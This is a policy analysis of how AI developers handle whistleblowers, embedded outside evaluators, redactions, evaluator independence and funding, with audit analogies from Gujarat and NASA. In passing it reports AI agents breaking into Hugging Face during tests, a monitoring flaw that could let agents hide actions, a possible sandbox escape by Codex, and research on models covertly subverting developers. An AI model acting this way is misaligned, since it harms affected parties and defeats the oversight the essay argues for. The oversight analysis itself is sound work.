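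The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to cover reports of breaches of the Act. If an employer treats someone badly after they report a breach, it has to prove that it had other, justified grounds. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. The directive works through the laws of EU countries, though, so it may do little for an employee in San Francisco. It also covers disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

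The US bill would fill the largest gap, because it covers a company's failure to respond to a danger even if no other law forbids that failure. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

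### Reporting channels inside companies

SB 53 also requires large developers to give protected employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and send quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

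Some companies had already set up their own reporting channels. OpenAI has a hotline for anonymous reports and has published its policy on raising concerns. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company was breaking the policy. It also promised protection from retaliation and a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer. The separate route is more important because the officer is a co-founder.

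Anonymity protects reviewers less when few people know the relevant facts. If only five people have seen a test result, an anonymous report about it leaves the company with five suspects. OpenAI's leak investigation shows that a company may ask to inspect their phones. An outside law firm could receive the reports and remove identifying details, and the company could promise not to try to identify the author.

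Quarterly summaries are also too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after staff first raised the alarm, so a quarterly summary of that first warning could have reached the directors long after the break-in. A channel meant to support a pause has to let an employee reach an independent director the same day, and that director needs the power to stop the work until the others can meet.

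## Giving outside reviewers access and the right to publish

Executives can't punish an outside reviewer with a pay cut or a transfer, but they decide what the reviewer sees and sometimes what it may publish. A review puts little pressure on anyone to pause if the reviewer never gets access to the dangerous model, or if only the company reads the findings.

No published agreement between an AI developer and an outside reviewer lets the reviewer halt a system. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, outsiders comment on a Risk Report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the "ultimate determination" about what to do. A critical review can still put pressure on them.

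A contract could go further and let the reviewer order a pause. In one version of the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, a shared auditor triggers the pauses. The main objection is that the tests are poor. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test setting. An auditor with a veto would make very expensive decisions based on such results. But the company has to rely on the same results, and it gains from interpreting them leniently. One compromise would let the reviewer order a halt of a week or two while independent directors examine the finding, so that a false alarm would cause a delay of days rather than months.

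### What a review agreement has to settle

Access is of little use to reviewers who don't have time to examine what they are given. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they conceded have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

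Reviewers also need to question staff, because logs seldom record why someone allowed something to happen. Logs from before the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, could show that a cybersecurity test kept running after an alert, but the people on call would have to explain what they thought was happening. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

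A company that chooses what reviewers examine can keep them away from its worst problems, perhaps without meaning to. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. A reviewer whose contract covered only one large training run might never have looked at those tests.

The agreement must also settle who can delay or redact the findings, and whether the reviewer may tell readers that something is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 reviews find a serious problem, and the company redacts the problem in 15 of them. It also redacts a harmless trade secret in 20 of the other 80. If readers can't tell which reports were redacted, they see 95 reports with no serious problem, 15 of which had one removed. If the reviewer may tell them, they can narrow their suspicion to the 35 redacted reports.

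If the redactions are secret, 95 reviews look clean and 15 of those hide a problem, so a clean review only lowers the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 16%. If the reviewer can disclose that the company removed something, readers can distinguish the 60 clean reviews with no redactions, which hide nothing, from the 35 that look clean but have redactions, 43% of which hide a problem. A company with nothing to hide then has a good reason to redact as little as possible.

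Delaying a report can do the same damage as redacting it, because a report that a company holds back until after a launch can't influence the decision to launch.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". Embedding them was the first step in his plan to slow AI development. About three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

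The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a ban on working at two laboratories at once would limit outside evaluation if it covered whole organisations, because only a handful do this work.

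Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing the withheld material.

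The company is developing three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for an organisation new to the company's systems, but it also gives the reviewer a reason to be agreeable.

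The top tier improves on earlier practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, explains that the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, but METR approved the final text.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, lists customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture among the grounds for redaction. Reuters, however, reports that METR can't see these three kinds of information at all. Withholding customer data is easy to justify. Privilege is more troublesome, because a company that investigates its accidents through its lawyers could withhold much of the evidence from reviewers. Architecture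 can also matter for safety. If a new design let a model reason without writing its reasoning down, monitors that read that reasoning would stop working, and the public would want to know.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the examiners' main strength, which is that they work for an agency that can order a bank to stop what it is doing. METR has no such power, but it can publish its findings, while bank examiners usually keep theirs confidential.

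### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that evaluators at OpenAI would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued the company, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the post and the evaluators' own statements at length. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

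| Evaluator | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of its monitors planned | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
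| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the researchers will see relevant code, data and training results, and be able to question versions of a model saved partway through training.

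OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property. It can also redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It cannot do either just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules on talking to staff are much tighter. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

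These rules would stop an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact. They would also discourage employees from sharing information that could embarrass the company, especially after OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers who link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. An evaluator could instead ensure accuracy by checking each claim before publishing it, without the company learning who made it.

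Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Von Arx complained that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, points to a footnote where the company concedes that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a level of access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

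OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can request official statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

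The critics are right about the pledge, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. But Apollo's terms are better than those of OpenAI's pilot in July and August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, whereas Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

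### What outside reviewers have found

The most important published findings come from work that began before the embedded programmes. The summer pilot found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. It also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards.

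METR carried out a more ambitious investigation of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its researchers used data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

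People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated that as very weak evidence, because the estimates came from informal polls that people answered quickly, and individual gains don't carry over to the whole company.

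Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR conceded that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR could say only that it had seen no major bottlenecks and wasn't confident of this.

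Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but Anthropic could still show the full report to a second evaluator or to government scientists, and let them state publicly whether they agree with METR. Even without a second review, the right to publish let METR announce that Anthropic was speeding up, although the company was about to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

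METR has also pushed Anthropic to revise its own documents. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research done by AI in the company's February Risk Report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. It kept the original review online and listed the differences between the two reviews, so readers can see what changed after the criticism.

### When Anthropic has to accept a review

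Anthropic invited most of these reviews voluntarily. Version 3.0 of its policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A report meets the second condition if a reasonable outside researcher couldn't judge the overall risk from the public version. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding, so executives alone can't block it. Only the company decides whether a model meets the threshold for "highly capable", which is two years' progress in one year.

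Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. Anthropic could dispute that, because METR measured the doubling against a later period than the policy's baseline of 2018 to 2024, and if AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone multiplied the pace by only about 1.8. Whether a review is required therefore depends on a close judgement by the company that would be reviewed. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

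Once a review is required, the terms are fairly strong. Anthropic must choose reviewers who have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and incentives to be candid. It must send them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and can redact their copy only where the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. The reviewers must also assess the redactions in the public version, and may criticise Anthropic's treatment of reviewers.

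The weak point is timing, because Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days but doesn't promise to wait for them before proceeding. METR's reviews have taken more than 30 days to appear. METR published its review of the February section on 8 May and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Reviews published this late can influence decisions about the next model but will often come too late for the model they describe.

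Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the decisions were safe.

### Independence

Expertise and access don't help much if the reviewer wants the company's business. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

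Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, Faculty, appears to fail that test. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will fund Faculty's work directly. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then. Faculty could write an honest report, but Accenture would have a lot to lose if a finding stopped Anthropic from selling a model. Anthropic concedes that the industry hasn't settled standards for access, reporting or funding.

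Goodfire is a milder case of the same problem. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, because it helps OpenAI's researchers debug training. This work may improve safety more than another critical report would, but people who help repair a model shouldn't also certify that the repair worked.

Even a nonprofit that accepts no fee for its evaluations, such as METR, depends on being invited back. If the laboratories choose their reviewers, an organisation that writes a harsh report can lose access to the next model. A public body could remove that pressure by assigning evaluators from an approved list. Fixed contracts that outlast any single report would also help.

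### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and OpenAI, which sent its president, Greg Brockman. The accord recommends that each company monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess both, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. These recommendations resemble the layers of control in internal auditing.

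The accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Still, it was a change for an administration that had distrusted the most likely reviewers. Eastland recalls in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

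The original text had no deadlines. After a meeting with the government's AI task force, the companies agreed in early December to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

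A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract that limits the auditor to a narrow subject and gives it no right to publish. OpenAI already presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the government accepts the agreements as support, the accord's standard will be lower than the one Altman set in September.

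### Audits required by law

The accord says that turning its measures into law "may make sense" eventually, but it doesn't create a legal duty to hire an auditor. California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit either. Under that law, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

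A disclosure rule still has some effect, because a developer that claims an outside review it never had would be making a false statement. But a developer can comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluators.

The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They are excused if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Few organisations can do this work, so a developer could often use the second exception, but it would struggle to do so if it had just turned down METR's terms.

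## How reviewers are paid

Qualified evaluators are scarce partly because nobody has settled who should pay them. In accounting, credit rating and pollution control, the company under review usually pays. Who pays matters for a pause because the payer can normally stop paying, and a reviewer who fears that has a reason to describe a serious danger as manageable.

### What repeat business is worth

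Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator charges a developer $2 million for a yearly review and keeps $500,000 of that as profit. As long as the developer is satisfied, there is a 90% chance each year that it will hire the evaluator again. The expected number of further reviews is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9,

which would bring in $4.5 million of profit.

Suppose the evaluator finds a fault serious enough to require a pause. If it reports the fault, the chance that the developer hires it next year drops to 50%. If it is rehired, the chance returns to 90% for each later year. The expected number of further reviews therefore falls from 9 to 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5, a loss of four reviews worth $2 million.

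Hiding the fault is risky too. Suppose exposure would cost the evaluator $10 million in business from other clients, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The expected loss is $1 million, half the $2 million it would lose by reporting the fault. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 20%.

The problem is much worse if the evaluator has other business with the developer. If the evaluator also earns $2 million a year in profit from selling the developer other services, and would lose all its work for the developer at once, an honest report costs it 4 × $2.5 million = $10 million. A dishonest report would cost it only the same amount, even if exposure were certain.

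Credit ratings provide some evidence of this effect. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Who can cut the money

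| Funding model | Who can cut the money | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for each review | The developer | After any report |
| Developer pays a fixed sum for several years | The developer | When the contract ends |
| Philanthropy | The donors | When a grant ends |
| Endowed trust | Nobody, if the investment income covers the costs | Only if the fund runs low and needs a top-up |
| Industry levy with assigned reviewers | The public body that sets the levy, or the legislature | When either revises the levy |
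| Public money | The government or legislature | At each budget, usually every year |

A fixed contract protects the reviewer until the last year, when the temptation is greater than under yearly contracts. With the numbers above, $2.5 million of profit would depend on renewing a five-year contract. A non-renewable contract removes that temptation, but the next reviewer then has to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

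After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A levy on the listed companies provides most of the board's money, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, approves its budget each year. The levy protects the inspectors' independence but not the auditors', because companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

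If a regulator funded reviewers by charging AI developers a fee for each model they released, a pause would cut the reviewers' income. A levy on developers' revenue from the previous year would avoid this for at least a year. For example, a 0.1% levy on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million.

Public funding makes reviewers financially independent of developers but dependent on politicians, who may want AI development to go faster. A government could shrink an evaluation agency without criticising its findings.

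### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how companies choose and pay their auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator.

Existing safeguards barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

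Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised.
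- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. They found that 29% of audits at these plants falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. The misreporting was worse for airborne particles, with auditors reporting 7% of plants as over the limit while the checks found 59%. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, but the checks found only 19% in that range. This suggests that auditors made up results that would satisfy the law without attracting attention.

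The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the checks.

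In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary). A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference. Limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues argue that those plants' readings were genuine.

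The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants only slightly over the limit. But it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where severe penalties were likely.

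The results can't be credited to central payment alone, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and re-checks. They had too few plants to test each part separately. They doubted that higher pay would have achieved much without checks, since auditors could have kept the extra money and changed nothing. Central payment without random assignment would still have let plants choose a lenient auditor. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported rose sharply when it began, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing.

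The extra cost was about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300, a figure that depends heavily on how they value cleaner air and water.

### Would it work for AI?

In its summary of the experiment, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, the research network J-PAL thinks it is reasonable to expect similar results from adapted versions in other industries. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere. The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI.

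A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later, but no instrument can settle whether an AI model would deceive its developer. Another team of evaluators could still rerun a sample of the first team's tests, or read the same logs and compare conclusions. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government laboratory could do this by planting known faults in a test model, then paying or rating evaluators according to how many they found.

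Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can assess advanced AI models, and some of those specialise in one danger, such as biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator would need that time too, so a regulator might assign one for three years and then replace it.

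The largest difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, while AI evaluators in the United States mostly report to the developer and the public. If nobody can order a halt, paying evaluators differently may make their reports more honest without leading to a pause.

### METR and its donors

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it bars donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Previously, it was open to donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding, according to an earlier forum post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*.

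METR has raised a lot of money from sources other than AI developers. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic programme. By August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It also receives support from the British government's AI Security Institute and a small income from a contract with the European AI Office.

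No developer can cut METR's grants after a harsh report. But developers give METR free access to their models, which it needs for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer could withdraw that access much faster than a foundation could end a grant.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends on organisations funded partly by Anthropic shares linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos covered the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz said his foundation holds all the shares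 and that he gets no personal benefit from them.

METR's public list of supporters doesn't name the organisations in Bass's allegation, though it includes pooled funds and ends with "many others". Even if the allegation were true, it wouldn't show that METR had softened a report, and METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up AI research was inconvenient for the company. But a foundation that holds many shares in a developer would lose money if a review led to a long pause. METR already promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It could also publish how much each large donor gives and whether that donor has a major stake in an AI company.

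### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already a business partner and is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

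A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued for a stricter standard, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on which part of its business is considered. The companies haven't said that Anthropic's whole $1 billion will go to Accenture, but if it did, Accenture would receive $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, but it could be a very large part of the income of Faculty, the Accenture business that does the evaluating.

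The open letter, which more than 100 AI researchers signed, says that developers shouldn't own or govern evaluators or do other business with them, and that evaluators' pay shouldn't depend on what they find. Accenture's fee may well meet the condition on pay, but the wider partnership appears to break the rule against other business, and that may matter more than the fee.

Anthropic presents direct payment as temporary, and The Straits Times quotes it as saying that, in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had already proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*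 reports. That would be a useful trial if outsiders could compare the results. For instance, Faculty and METR could examine the same model separately and each publish its findings before seeing the other's.

### Who assigns the evaluator

Even if evaluators were paid from a pooled fund, a developer that chose its own evaluator could still favour a lenient one. Reuters reports that experts already worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing who reviews them.

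In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes that models above a threshold of computing power should have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which would provide the kind of penalty that made honest audits effective in Gujarat.

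Inspection could include rating evaluators on the quality of their work, but Amodei's outline leaves open who would match evaluators with developers. Credit rating shows why the matching matters. The SEC had recognised the main American rating agencies for decades, but banks still chose which agencies rated their mortgage securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to such securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

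In a combined system for AI, a public body could collect a levy from developers, keep a list of approved evaluators and assign one to each developer at random from those with the right skills. It would repeat some of their evaluations and give less work to evaluators who kept missing planted faults. Developers could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but not choose the replacement. The public body would become the obvious target for lobbying, so it should publish its assignments and ratings.

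### A trust for reviewers the company creates

A company can also set up its own review body and fund it in advance. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, committed $130 million to a trust for its Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling.

Facebook expected the trust's initial $130 million to last about six years, so it was more a long advance payment than a true endowment. Meta promised another $150 million in 2022, but as the company under review, it has to agree to each new contribution. Spending $130 million over six years comes to about $22 million a year. To pay that much indefinitely from a 4% return after inflation, the trust would need about $550 million. A frontier AI developer could afford that, and its reviewers would never have to ask it for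 more unless their costs grew.

### Budgets inside the company

Staff reviewers don't depend on a contract, but the managers they review may still control their budgets. This was the case at NASA when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigation board found that the shuttle programme's safety organisation depended on the programme for its resources, so cost and schedule pressures could influence its work without anyone intending it.

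The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set engineering standards, decide alone whether to waive them and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". An engineer could then refuse a waiver without spending the launch manager's money or missing a deadline of their own.

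Moving the budget up one level doesn't remove all the pressure. NASA headquarters had set a demanding deadline for the International Space Station, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this deadline influenced managers' decisions about the shuttle. The chief executive of an AI company is in a similar position. The independent directors should therefore approve the safety reviewers' budget, and executives shouldn't be able to cut it during the year without the directors' consent.

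Reviewers of AI systems need a budget of computing power as well as money. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and created a team for this under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

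The promise was vague, which was part of the problem. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and reserved 20 units for the team each year for four years. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700, the team's share would fall from 20% to 6.7%, 2.2% and finally 0.7%. If the 20 units were instead a total spread evenly over the four years, the team would get 5 units a year, only 5% of OpenAI's computing power even in the first year. OpenAI could have claimed to keep its promise in either case, and outsiders had no figures to check.

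In August 2024 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This could be more than OpenAI had promised before, because the earlier pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023. But the new pledge also covers a much wider range of work, and OpenAI could count ordinary product safety towards it. Under a firmer promise, OpenAI would reserve a percentage of each quarter's total computing power, define which work counts, let the head of the safety team decide how to use the reserved share, and publish the amount used.

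OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar staffing problem. The company's agreements with California and Delaware require its public benefit corporation to provide the nonprofit with the resources and personnel it reasonably needs for its mission. Yet as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no sign of dedicated oversight staff. Unless the committee has help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, its part-time members have to rely on the company's employees to tell them which models need attention.

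Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to the company's technology, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. The nonprofit could also hire its own specialists to work for the committee, and the company would have no say over their pay. Fifty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.01% of the nearly $200 billion that the nonprofit's OpenAI shares were worth in September.

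## Budgeting for the cost of a pause

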